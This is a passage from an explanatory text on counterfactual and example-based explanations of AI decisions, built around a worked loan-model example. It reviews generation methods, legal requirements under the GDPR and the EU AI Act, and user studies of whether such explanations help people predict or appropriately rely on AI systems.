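A simple safeguard is to keep every value within the range found in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did for a network that predicts diabetes. Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, go further and train a second model to produce counterfactuals that are meant to be statistically indistinguishable from real cases and to differ from the original in only a few respects. In one example, an abnormal heart trace is turned into a normal one. The trained model can also produce counterfactuals in batches, whereas Wachter and colleagues' method needs a new search for every case.

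Methods usually keep counterfactuals feasible by forbidding certain changes. They can hold a person's age fixed, for example, or allow income only to rise. This makes the advice more realistic, but Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation restricted to what people can change might conceal that a decision depended largely on race. If Wachter and colleagues had forbidden any change to race, the two Black students would have heard only about their exam scores.

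A bank can give several counterfactuals instead of one. Wachter and colleagues suggest running the search from different random starting points and keeping the different results. This wouldn't work for our loan model, because its sum has only one lowest point and every search would end at the same smaller loan. DiCE, a method published by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan in 2020, looks for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the original but far from one another. It would therefore favour offering one counterfactual with a smaller loan and another with a higher income over offering two with loans of 17,500 and 17,400.

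### Side effects and moving targets

Changing one fact about an applicant often changes others, a complication left out of the example so far. Suppose the bank tells her that an income of 60,000 would have been enough, and she finds a new job that pays exactly that. Her time in the job falls to zero, so she scores −0.4 and the model refuses her again. In the new job, she would have needed 68,000. If she had stayed in her old job for two more years and received regular raises, 52,000 would have been enough. Barocas and colleagues use the same two routes to a higher income, a new job and a raise, to show that changing a feature is different from taking an action.

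One solution is to search for the set of actions that would lead to the desired decision with the least effort. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), whose work White and d'Avila Garcez summarise, do this using a causal model to work out everything each action would change. The model has to be at least roughly right, and people rarely have one that is.

Wachter and colleagues defend doing without a causal model. They argue that accurate ones are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and that one important use of counterfactuals, checking the data for mistakes, doesn't need them. Suppose our applicant has been in her job for seven years but the bank recorded two. When she hears that seven years would have been enough, she knows she was refused because of the error. No causal model is needed here, because correcting the record has no effect on her income.

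The model may also change while she is acting on the advice. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, perhaps because of a recession or because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. If retraining lowers the constant in the loan model from −1 to −1.2, a loan of 17,500 scores −0.2 and the applicant has to lower her request to 15,000. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues think the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the model had since changed.

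A bank unwilling to promise this could leave a margin and recommend 15,000, though that asks more of her than today's model requires. It could also give a range, such as any loan from 10,000 to 15,000. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested such interval counterfactuals in a study of 236 people who estimated house prices. Only the group given intervals estimated significantly better than people without explanations, but the kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other.

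### Choosing an "even if"

A semifactual needs a change that leaves the decision the same. "Even with an income of 40,100 the model would have refused you" is true but not worth saying, so a good semifactual usually involves a larger change. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) examines one way to find such a change, which is to use a counterfactual as a guide. In the loan model, the counterfactual for income puts the decision boundary at 60,000. The search can step back to 59,000, which scores −0.05 and is still refused. Because a higher income never lowers the score, the model would also refuse every income between 40,000 and 59,000.

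But the largest change is not always the best one to mention. An applicant who hears that even an income of 59,000 would have been too little may well conclude that her income makes no difference, when 60,000 would have got her the loan. Telling her that even 50,000 would have been too little rules out less, but it is more helpful if she would earn that much by taking a second job. A semifactual can also be good news. The model approved the applicant's sister for 30,000 with a score of 0.55, and the bank could tell the sister that it would have approved her even for 36,000.

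### Which counterfactual would people choose?

Distance is a stand-in for how hard a change would be, but researchers have rarely checked whether it matches what people prefer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies about loans.

In the pilot study, 20 people recruited online saw two sets of changes for each of 20 rejected applications. Either set would have led to approval, and participants picked the one they found more acceptable. One set was nearer by the usual measure, which treats all factors as equally hard to change. The other was nearer when the researchers weighted each factor by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants chose the set nearer by the usual measure in 63.81% of cases.

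The researchers used only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so the 64% figure doesn't show how often nearness matches people's preferences in general. On these pairs, the researchers' own weights did worse than no weights. The participants' comments suggest why. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less, which the weights had not anticipated, and people ranked the factors very differently.

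The main study therefore estimated weights for each person. Its 41 participants, many of them probably students or their acquaintances, had two video interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between two sets of changes for each of 25 rejected applications, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how difficult each person found a change in income, credit score, employment type, education or loan amount. In the second, participants saw 15 new pairs in which one option was easier according to their own weights and the other was easier according to the usual measure. On average, they chose the option that was easier according to their own weights 80.2% of the time.

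The researchers also made some changes gradually larger, and most participants eventually refused them. One said they couldn't realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Rounding the figures made no difference to what people chose.

Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-stage model of how people choose. The model first discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the nearest remaining option, using that person's weights to measure distance. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.37%), a sample so small that three more errors would have lowered the figure to 75%. The researchers also built the model from the same interviews and acknowledge that it may fit them too closely. The rise from 63.81% to 84.37% doesn't measure an improvement, because the two figures come from different people choosing between different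 pairs. Nobody in either study had to carry out the changes they chose.

The idea of personal limits is still useful for our applicant. Suppose she needs at least 25,000, can't expect to earn more than 48,000 and is willing to wait a year. Then none of the three single changes is possible for her. But an income of 48,000, three years in the job and a loan of 25,000 together score exactly 0, so the model would approve her. This combination comes to 1.8 on the first scale in the table, compared with 1.25 for the smaller loan alone. Neither a search for the nearest approval nor a search for the fewest changes would have returned it.

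### Who decides what she hears?

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations rest on four easily overlooked assumptions. Two of them are that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do and that the training data provide a sensible scale. A third is that the decision has nothing to do with the rest of the person's life. For example, someone who needs the better health insurance at a new job is unlikely to stay in their old job for the sake of a credit score, and the bank doesn't know about the insurance.

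The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, has only two outcomes and responds consistently as a person moves in the recommended direction. Our loan model does respond consistently, but a more complicated one might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. Someone who followed advice to stay longer could then overshoot that range.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the bank can choose which counterfactual to show. Suppose, as before, that the bank offers the standard interest rate from a score of 0 and a reduced rate from 0.5. Our applicant would get the standard rate on a loan of 17,500 and the reduced rate on a loan of 11,250. Both counterfactuals are true, but a bank that earns more from the first has a reason to mention only that one, and she may never learn that she could have had a cheaper loan. Barocas and colleagues see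 this as a general problem, because any explanation that leaves out most of the model gives power to whoever decides what to include.

Under US credit law, the explanation a lender gives can differ from the nearest counterfactual. The law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. One method in the official guidance compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose that on average those people earn 42,000, have been in their jobs for five years and borrow 25,000. Compared with them, our applicant loses 0.1 points on income, 0.6 on time in the job and 0.4 on the loan. The principal reason for refusing her is therefore her time in the job, because it counted most against her. The nearest counterfactual (with the wider loan spread) changes the loan instead, because that is what she could most easily have changed,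 at least on the bank's scale.

These objections have partial answers. The bank could show several counterfactuals or let applicants try out changes for themselves. This would give applicants more options, but it would also reveal more of the model, which many companies want to keep secret. The bank could also tailor its advice to each person, but Barocas and colleagues fear that this would require a lender to collect intimate details about health, family and plans. The study by Choudhury and colleagues suggests a less intrusive way, in which applicants can state their own limits without giving reasons. They would still have to trust the bank not to use their answers against them, for example by exploiting how much they are prepared to put up with.

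### Does one counterfactual explain anything?

White and d'Avila Garcez raise a more basic objection, drawing on the philosopher James Woodward. He holds that a causal explanation needs both a general relationship between causes and effect and answers to "what if" questions. A single counterfactual answers one such question but doesn't give the general relationship.

Their example is a Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and is told that he would have got a loan if he earned $35,000. His income may have no effect on the model's decision until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is true in either case, but it doesn't show how much income matters compared with other factors or whether the factors affect each other.

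The CLEAR method gives people an equation as well as counterfactuals. It varies the input around the case in question and fits the equation to the model's responses. In one example, a neural network put the probability that a person earned over $50,000 at 26%. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 57%, while the equation predicted 61%. CLEAR reports the difference, so the user can see how closely the equation matches the network.

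Hoffman and colleagues were replying to White and d'Avila Garcez when they said that a counterfactual invites exploration. In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, they describe White and d'Avila Garcez as claiming that counterfactuals lack explanatory value. That overstates the claim, because White and d'Avila Garcez want every explanation to include counterfactuals and say only that counterfactuals are not enough on their own.

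The reply also works better for some systems than for others. If the applicant can change the figures on a screen and watch the decision, one counterfactual may well be a useful starting point. If she gets a letter that mentions only the 17,500, she can't test other figures, and she could mistake that one for a general rule, as she and her friend did. An equation would prevent that mistake, but White and d'Avila Garcez accept that an accurate one may be too complicated for people without technical training, and that a bank customer may only want to know which factors mattered most.

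### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but recommended that organisations give counterfactuals anyway. The EU's highest court has since said more about what people can demand.

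The case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency invoked trade secrecy. It gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and an expert later advised that she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the values the agency had assigned to her.

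The Court of Justice of the European Union states in the press release on its judgment that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. The Court adds that it "could" be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This nearly describes a counterfactual and would also cover a semifactual, but "could" means that neither is required. The Court also considers that merely handing over an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If our bank sent the applicant only its scoring formula, she could in principle predict every decision the model makes, but the bank would probably still not have met its obligation.

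Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision. It applies when the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026, *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*). The trade association Leaseurope notes that AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the article could well cover our loan model. Article 86 doesn't specify counterfactuals or any other form of explanation.

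As of October 2026, it is unclear whether people can already use this right. The original Article 113, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, and its exceptions don't mention Article 86. But in July 2026 the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the amendment moves the date for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk are among those postponed.

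On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems it covers won't apply to credit models until December 2027. If our applicant invoked Article 86 today, the bank could argue that its model doesn't yet count as high-risk. Until a court or regulator settles the question, she would do better to rely on the GDPR, provided the model made the decision without meaningful human involvement.

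## Do counterfactual explanations help people anticipate the system?

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred methods for generating counterfactuals. They often claim that their method suits human users because its counterfactuals are close to the original case, plausible or easy to act on, but few have tested this. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Only 21% of these papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested the specific properties that the proposed method was meant to have. Other writers report these counts slightly differently. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, say that fewer than 20% of almost 120 papers tested how people understood the explanations. Röber and colleagues say that only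 7% of papers proposing a method include any user evaluation, but that figure seems to be the share that tested specific properties.

Suppose our applicant's brother wants a loan too. He earns 45,000, has been in his job for three years and wants to borrow 24,000. The bank has told her that the model would have approved a loan of 17,500. The bank could instead have given her a causal explanation, which names a fact behind the decision, such as "The model refused you because you asked for 30,000." She can't tell from either explanation whether the model will approve her brother (it will refuse him, with a score of −0.07), but one of them might give her a better idea of how the model works.

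### "If" against "because"

Celar and Byrne compared these two wordings in four online experiments. They report a total of 731 participants, although the four samples they describe add up to 720. In the first experiment, participants learned about SafeLimit, an app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses the person's weight and gender, how much they drank, over how long, and whether they had eaten. Participants saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases.

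Some participants read counterfactuals, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Others read the matching causal explanation, that Zoe was under the limit because she drank little. The rest saw the same cases relabelled as chemicals. The app was called ChemSafe and decided whether a chemical was safe to handle. For example, a person's weight became an "occupational exposure limit" and the units of alcohol became a pH value. The values and the logic were the same, so the two versions differed only in whether people already knew something about the subject.

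People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful. The wording accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, leaving aside the effect of familiarity (partial eta squared = 0.11). But it made no difference to how well people predicted the app's decisions (p = 0.71) or how confident they were. Familiarity made more difference. People predicted correctly 66% of the time for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

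| Experiment | People | App's decisions | Task | Matched the app: alcohol | Matched the app: chemicals | Better wording for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | correct | predict the app | 66% | 56% | neither |
| 2 | 173 | correct | decide for oneself | 63% | 57% | counterfactual |
| 3a | 184 | reversed | predict the app | 42% | 52% | neither |
| 3b | 186 | reversed | decide for oneself | 43% | 53% | neither |

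In the second experiment, participants imagined that each new case was about themselves and said whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the app's. This time counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions, but the effect was small (partial eta squared of 0.03) and varied between cases. Counterfactuals had the advantage in eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations in six.

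Much of this unevenness depended on whether the outcome was good or bad. When the right answer was that it was safe to go ahead, people who had read counterfactuals did better by about 15 percentage points, going by the midpoint of the reported confidence interval. When it was unsafe, those who had read causal explanations did better by about 8 points. The net gain from counterfactuals is therefore only about half a case in 16. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. Counterfactuals mention it when the decision was good news, and causal explanations mention it when the decision was bad news.

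This is awkward for lending, where counterfactuals mostly go to people who have been refused. If the pattern carries over, our applicant would learn more from "because you asked for 30,000" than from a counterfactual. Her sister, whom the model approved after ten years in her job, would learn more from hearing that the model would have refused her if she had been there only seven. But the researchers found the pattern while checking how consistent the effect was across cases, so it needs a separate test.

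The last two experiments reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations, so that people using SafeLimit read, for instance, that someone would have been over the limit if they had drunk less. Neither wording now had an advantage in ratings or accuracy. The advantage of the familiar subject reversed, with people finding the explanations much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals and matching the app's decisions less often.

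There were only two possible answers, so the 42% in the table means that 58% of people's answers matched those of a working app, straight after they had seen 16 cases in which this app did the opposite. They were also more confident than the people who saw chemicals. They seem to have predicted what a sensible app would decide and paid little attention to what this one had done. If so, much of the 66% in the first experiment probably came from what people already knew about alcohol. For chemicals, where they had no such knowledge, people were only six points above chance after 16 explained cases. All the cases were close to the limit, which made the task hard, and everyone got explanations, so we can't tell how much of those six points came from the explanations.

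### Compared with no explanation

Warren and colleagues did include such a group in the earlier study from which Celar and Byrne took SafeLimit. (A published version appeared as Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023), *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems*.) Their 127 participants first judged 40 people to be over or under the limit. After each answer they saw the app's decision with a counterfactual, a causal explanation, or no explanation. They then judged 40 more people without feedback.

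Across both parts, the group with counterfactuals was right 63.6% of the time, the group with causal explanations 61.4%, and the group without explanations 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the group without explanations was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two more correct answers in every 40.

The counterfactuals in this study contained numbers, such as "3 units instead of 4", so they gave people a value on the other side of the decision boundary. The causal explanations did not, and neither did Celar and Byrne's vaguer "more units". That may be why counterfactuals did slightly better here, though their lead over causal explanations was small enough to be due to chance.

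Participants were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, although they learned about as much from each. On a scale from 8 to 40, satisfaction averaged 27.8 for counterfactuals and 22.8 for causal explanations, a significant difference, and trust in the app followed the same pattern. The group without explanations averaged 25.9, which was not significantly different from either. So the gap reflects a dislike of causal explanations at least as much as a liking for counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who can already see that John drank five units learns nothing new from "because he drank 5 units".

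Accuracy also depended on the type of feature. In the second part, the researchers asked people to base each judgment on one particular feature. People did better with gender and with a full or empty stomach, which have only two values, than with weight, drinking time or units. They also improved on the two-valued features between the first part and the second, but not on the others. This improvement was similar in all three groups, so the explanations did not cause it. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of different values matters, since the materials contained 60 different drinking times and 36 different weights. All three factors in our loan model can take many values. If the model also considered whether a contract was permanent or temporary, our applicant would probably find it easier to learn how it treats contracts than how it treats income.

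Other researchers found no gain over giving no explanation. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment, apparently the one van der Waa and colleagues published in 2021, with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some participants saw contrastive explanations as rules, and others saw them as examples. The rules helped people identify which factor had decided the dose and made them feel they understood the app. Yet neither group predicted the app's advice better than people without explanations, and both groups tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Apparently, knowing which factor decided one dose did not help people work out where the dose would change in the next case.

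### Compared with factor weights, rules and prototypes

A sentence beginning with "because" is a fairly weak baseline. Hase and Bansal tested stronger ones using the same prediction tests. LIME estimates factor weights by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around a single case. Anchor looks for a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. A third method showed the prototype, a known case that the model treated as most similar. The fourth, which was closest to a counterfactual, showed a path of small edits leading from the original case across the decision boundary, with the model's score at each step. Hase and Bansal also tested a combination of all four.

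The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked with neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000. For forward simulation, they studied 16 cases, predicted the network's decisions on new ones, studied the same 16 again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. For counterfactual simulation, they made each prediction twice, first without an explanation of the original decision and then with one. The researchers chose cases so that the network was wrong half the time, which meant that guessing the true answer would not help.

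The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. Without explanations, people correctly predicted the system's output about 70% of the time on new cases and 63% on edited ones.

| Explanation | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Factor weights (LIME) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Rule (Anchor) | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Path across the decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
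| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these ten changes, only the gain of 9.5 points from prototypes was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by subject instead, only factor weights for the income data had a significant effect, a gain of 11.3 points. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. The boundary path's true effect on edited cases could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 14, so the study doesn't show that such paths are useless.

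One of the film reviews shows how they can fail. The network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. The path ended at a version it judged negative, in which the film had become "sappy", "form" had become "link" and "rich" had become "unique". Participants then had to predict its verdict on another version, with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" in place of three of the original words. The network judged this version negative too, but only seven of 13 answers were right across all the kinds of explanation, none of which had improved people's accuracy. Someone who has seen one set of edits reverse the verdict still has to work out whether a different set changes whatever the verdict depended on. Our applicant has the same difficulty predicting the decision on her brother's application, which differs from hers in all three respects.

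Here too, people's ratings did not reliably show which explanations helped them predict the system. For the income data, people gave prototypes the lowest average rating of the five methods (4.2 out of 7) and factor weights the highest (5.4). Hase and Bansal also checked whether people predicted better after an explanation they had rated highly. For film reviews, the estimated difference in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 ranged from −2.9 to +5.2 points, which is compatible with no relationship.

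### More counterfactuals, and more control over them

Perhaps one counterfactual is too little to learn from. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people who could explore several counterfactuals understood more and were more satisfied than people who saw only one.

Interval counterfactuals also give people more information, but in the house-price study by Röber and colleagues, they made no clear difference to how well people anticipated the model. Each counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at 50,000 less. Intervals helped people estimate real prices while they could see the AI's own valuation. Participants then had to estimate both the real price and the AI's valuation for 20 more houses without seeing that valuation, and no group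 was significantly better than any other at either. The paper's abstract nevertheless credits intervals with improving "model understanding".

Kölmel and colleagues tested the effect of giving people control over the counterfactuals they see. Their 64 participants, students in technical subjects at Karlsruhe, had half an hour to find out how a model classified cases. Each case was described by five factors, labelled only A to E so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Three of the factors affected the result. Everyone could choose from ten cases and ask for as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. One group had no further control. For a second group, the program randomly varied which factors it was more likely to change. The third group could set this themselves with sliders or exclude a factor altogether.

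People with sliders explored about twice as much as the first group, averaging 124 selections and requests compared with 63, but they did not learn more. The three groups averaged 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4 out of ten on a test that asked which factors mattered, what the model would decide in new cases and which change would reverse a decision. The slider group found the task the most mentally demanding and the most frustrating, and rated their own understanding lowest, at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the group that had no control.

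Kölmel and colleagues think people used the sliders to make the task manageable. Participants excluded a third of the factors, and put effort into operating the tool that could have gone into understanding the model. More exploration brought no more understanding in this experiment, which bears on the argument that counterfactuals are valuable because they invite people to explore. But the rules were simple and everyone scored fairly well, which left little room for improvement. With about 21 people in each group, the researchers could also easily have missed a modest difference. And since all three groups saw counterfactuals, the study can't show how much the counterfactuals contributed.

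### Why the experiments disagree

Röber and colleagues cite the study by Warren and colleagues twice, once as evidence that counterfactuals improve understanding and once as a study that failed to confirm it. Both citations are defensible, because counterfactuals did better than no explanation but not significantly better than causal explanations. Celar and Byrne compared counterfactuals only with causal explanations, so they would have missed any benefit that both kinds of explanation share.

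People's accuracy also depends on the task. Warren and colleagues mention two studies in which people found it harder to work out how a change would affect a decision than to predict a decision from the facts. Dai (2025), in *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, a thesis reporting 13 experiments, separates prediction from diagnosis. In prediction, people reason from causes to effects, for example to judge what the model will decide about someone with an income of 40,000, two years in the job and a loan of 15,000. In diagnosis, they reason from effects to causes, for example to judge whether an approved applicant with that income and those two years asked for more or less than 20,000. People's accuracy differed between the two kinds of question. Counterfactuals about the past ("if you had asked for less") and statements about the future ("if you ask for less") helped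 people equally and satisfied them equally. An experiment that asks only one kind of question may therefore reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for the other.

Familiar topics create another problem, because people can score well on them without learning anything from the explanations. The reversed version of SafeLimit revealed this, but a study whose system behaves sensibly would not. Unfamiliar topics avoid the problem, but everyone performs close to chance on them. A loan model probably falls in between. Most people have some idea of what a bank wants, but not of how many years in a job make up for 10,000 of income.

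Finally, researchers measure different things. Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer studied whether it matters if a counterfactual describes a better or a worse outcome than the real one. According to AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), an interview with Kuhl, they measured performance by the number of aliens that participants generated in each round. This measures how well people can get results out of a system, which is close to what a loan applicant wants but different from predicting what the system will decide about somebody else.

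Even ratings depend on what the researchers ask. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people scenes from automated homes and offices, such as a meeting-room door that was unexpectedly locked. Participants rated the language of causal explanations much clearer than that of counterfactuals (an average of 4.24 compared with 2.94), but rated the usefulness of their content about the same (3.53 and 3.65). They preferred causal explanations when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system was doing. The group was small and made up of the researchers' personal contacts, and nobody tested what they had understood. Still, the results suggest that Celar and Byrne's participants might have liked counterfactuals less if they had been in a hurry.

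### Agreement without understanding

In the one clear success in Celar and Byrne's experiments, counterfactuals made people's decisions more accurate. But a decision counted as accurate if it matched the app's, so counterfactuals made people agree with the app more often, which was good because the app was right.

Dai studied a situation in which an AI's being right can't explain why people agree with it. In five of the thesis's experiments, people faced a type of risky choice that psychologists have long used to study the effect of wording. In the classic version, one programme will save 200 of 600 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. On average, both programmes save the same number of people. Most people choose the certain option, but when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved, most choose the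 gamble.

In Dai's experiments, an AI system proposed the choice that people don't typically make. Without an explanation, people were more reluctant to switch to it than when a human expert proposed it. When they also read a counterfactual explanation, they switched. Dai takes this as a sign that the counterfactual led people to consider the alternative, which is arguably better than following the wording of the problem. But the switch does not show that they learned anything about how the AI reaches its proposals. A counterfactual explanation might have increased people's acceptance of a bad proposal just as much.

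The house-price study provides similar evidence. In its last part, people chose for each of 30 houses whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves, and good estimates improved their chance of winning a gift card. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than people without explanations, although they had been no better at predicting its estimates. This difference disappeared for houses where the researchers hid three of the ten facts. Relying on the AI may well have helped people, since they tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, which they acknowledge would be necessary to find out whether the extra trust was warranted.

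Celar and Byrne's final experiment is more reassuring. When the app was always wrong, counterfactuals did no more than causal explanations to bring people's own decisions into line with it, even for chemicals, where people lacked the knowledge to spot the errors. But real systems are seldom wrong every time. A loan officer works with a model that is mostly right, and a counterfactual doesn't help her find its mistakes. Of the two earlier applicants who scored −1.04, one defaulted and the other repaid, but the counterfactual for both is that the model would have approved a loan of 15,000.

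## When does an analogy explain a decision?

The bank could show our applicant a real application instead of a counterfactual, which describes one that nobody made. Suppose a man also asked for 30,000, earned 42,000 and had been in his job for eight years, and the model approved him with a score of 0.3. She scored −1.0. Of the 1.3 points between them, his extra income accounts for 0.1 and his six extra years in the job for 1.2, so their scores differ mainly because of time in the job.

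Explanations of AI also use looser comparisons. A medical system might explain that a pattern in a mole points to cancer just as a beak points to a bird, and a bank might describe its model as about as accurate as the weather forecast. Unlike the man's approval, which was an actual decision by the model and so is evidence of how it behaves, these comparisons provide no evidence about the system. They help only if they make a true statement about it easier to understand.

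### Which past case is similar?

The usual way to find a similar case is a nearest-neighbour search, which measures the distance from the applicant to every past case and returns the closest. As with counterfactuals, the result depends on how the differences are scaled. Suppose the bank's records also include a woman who wanted 30,000, had been in her job for two years and earned 55,000. If the search adds up the differences in thousands and years, the man is 8 away from our applicant and the woman is 15 away. But the model gives a year in the job four times the weight of a thousand of income. Once the search multiplies each difference by the model's weight, the man is 1.3 away and the woman only 0.75. The model also refused the woman, with a score of −0.25.

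Either case could be worth showing to the applicant. The man's case works like a counterfactual because it shows a way to get approved. The woman's case works like a semifactual because it shows that 15,000 more in income would not have been enough. But real cases, unlike invented ones, often differ from the applicant's in several respects at once.

The search can mislead the applicant more seriously if it uses facts that the model ignores. If she is a nurse, a bank clerk might choose another nurse of the same age, from the same street, whom the model approved. They look alike to a person, but the model doesn't use occupation, age or address, and the other nurse may have got her loan because she asked for only 10,000.

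A neural network has no short list of weights that the search can use to measure similarity. Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane proposed pairing the network with a second program that looks up similar cases, an arrangement they call a twin system. The second program bases its measure of similarity on the network, for example by comparing how much each feature contributed to the output. In our loan model, the applicant's contributions are 2.0 for income, 0.4 for time in the job and −2.4 for the loan, and the approved man's are 2.1, 1.6 and −2.4. The contributions are close for income and identical for the loan, so the difference for time in the job explains the different decisions.

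Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used ExMatchina, a similar method for images. It returns the training images whose activations in a late layer, the numbers the network computes there on the way to its answer, are most like those of the new image.

In both methods the network decides first, and the search for similar cases comes afterwards. Some other networks learn a set of prototypes, which are typical examples of each outcome, and decide by comparing the new case with them. Imagine a different loan model that stores one typical safe borrower (income 50,000, six years in the job, loan 20,000) and one typical risky borrower (30,000, one year, 35,000), and goes by whichever is nearer. If a distance of 1 means 10,000 of income, two years in the job or 10,000 of loan, our applicant is 4 away from the safe borrower and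 2 away from the risky one, so this model refuses her too. Here the comparison is the actual reason for the decision. She would still need to know how the model measures distance before she could use the prototypes to predict anything, and that may be why a prototype alone doesn't always help. (In Hase and Bansal's experiment, prototypes helped people predict decisions on edited cases but not on new ones.)

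### Convincing examples of a wrong answer

The more closely a search for similar cases follows what the model uses, the more it reproduces the model's mistakes. In the earlier example, the model refused a man who had just changed employers after fifteen years in the same trade. It treated him as a newcomer, but he repaid his loan elsewhere. A search based on the model's weights would return other people with one year in their job. Most of them probably were newcomers, and the model would have refused them too. A loan officer who looked at these cases would think the man's refusal was justified.

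An experiment by Casolin and colleagues suggests that this danger is real. They asked 274 people to name the bird species in each of 12 photos, with reference pictures available. People gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI identified seven of the 12 birds correctly, but participants knew only that it did about as well as an average person.

One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the parts of the photo that contributed most to it, highlighted by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature adds to a model's output. A third saw the two most similar training images, and a fourth saw those images with highlighting.

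| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted features | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar images | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar images with highlighting | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw similar images. People in the combined group accepted good corrections significantly more often than people who saw only highlighting, but they also abandoned right answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. Similar images therefore seem to have made both right and wrong AI suggestions more persuasive. No kind of explanation led to better results than the suggestion alone.

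In the second part of the study, participants saw the explanations for four more photos and had to guess which species the AI had named. For one photo, which the AI got wrong, both similar images showed the species it had named, and participants who saw these images guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often than those who saw highlighting. For another, which the AI got right, only one of the two similar images showed the species it had named, and participants who saw them guessed its answer 29 points less often than those who saw highlighting. Each figure comes from a single photo, so it may reflect something peculiar to that photo.

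People can also pass this test easily by looking at what the similar images show. If both show a sparrow, the AI presumably said "sparrow". Hase and Bansal pointed out that explanations can give away the answer in this way, and Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that people could work out what the AI had predicted without knowing why. It is worrying that people who saw such images in the first part were more easily misled, even though the images may show a visibly different bird, which is a clue that the AI is wrong.

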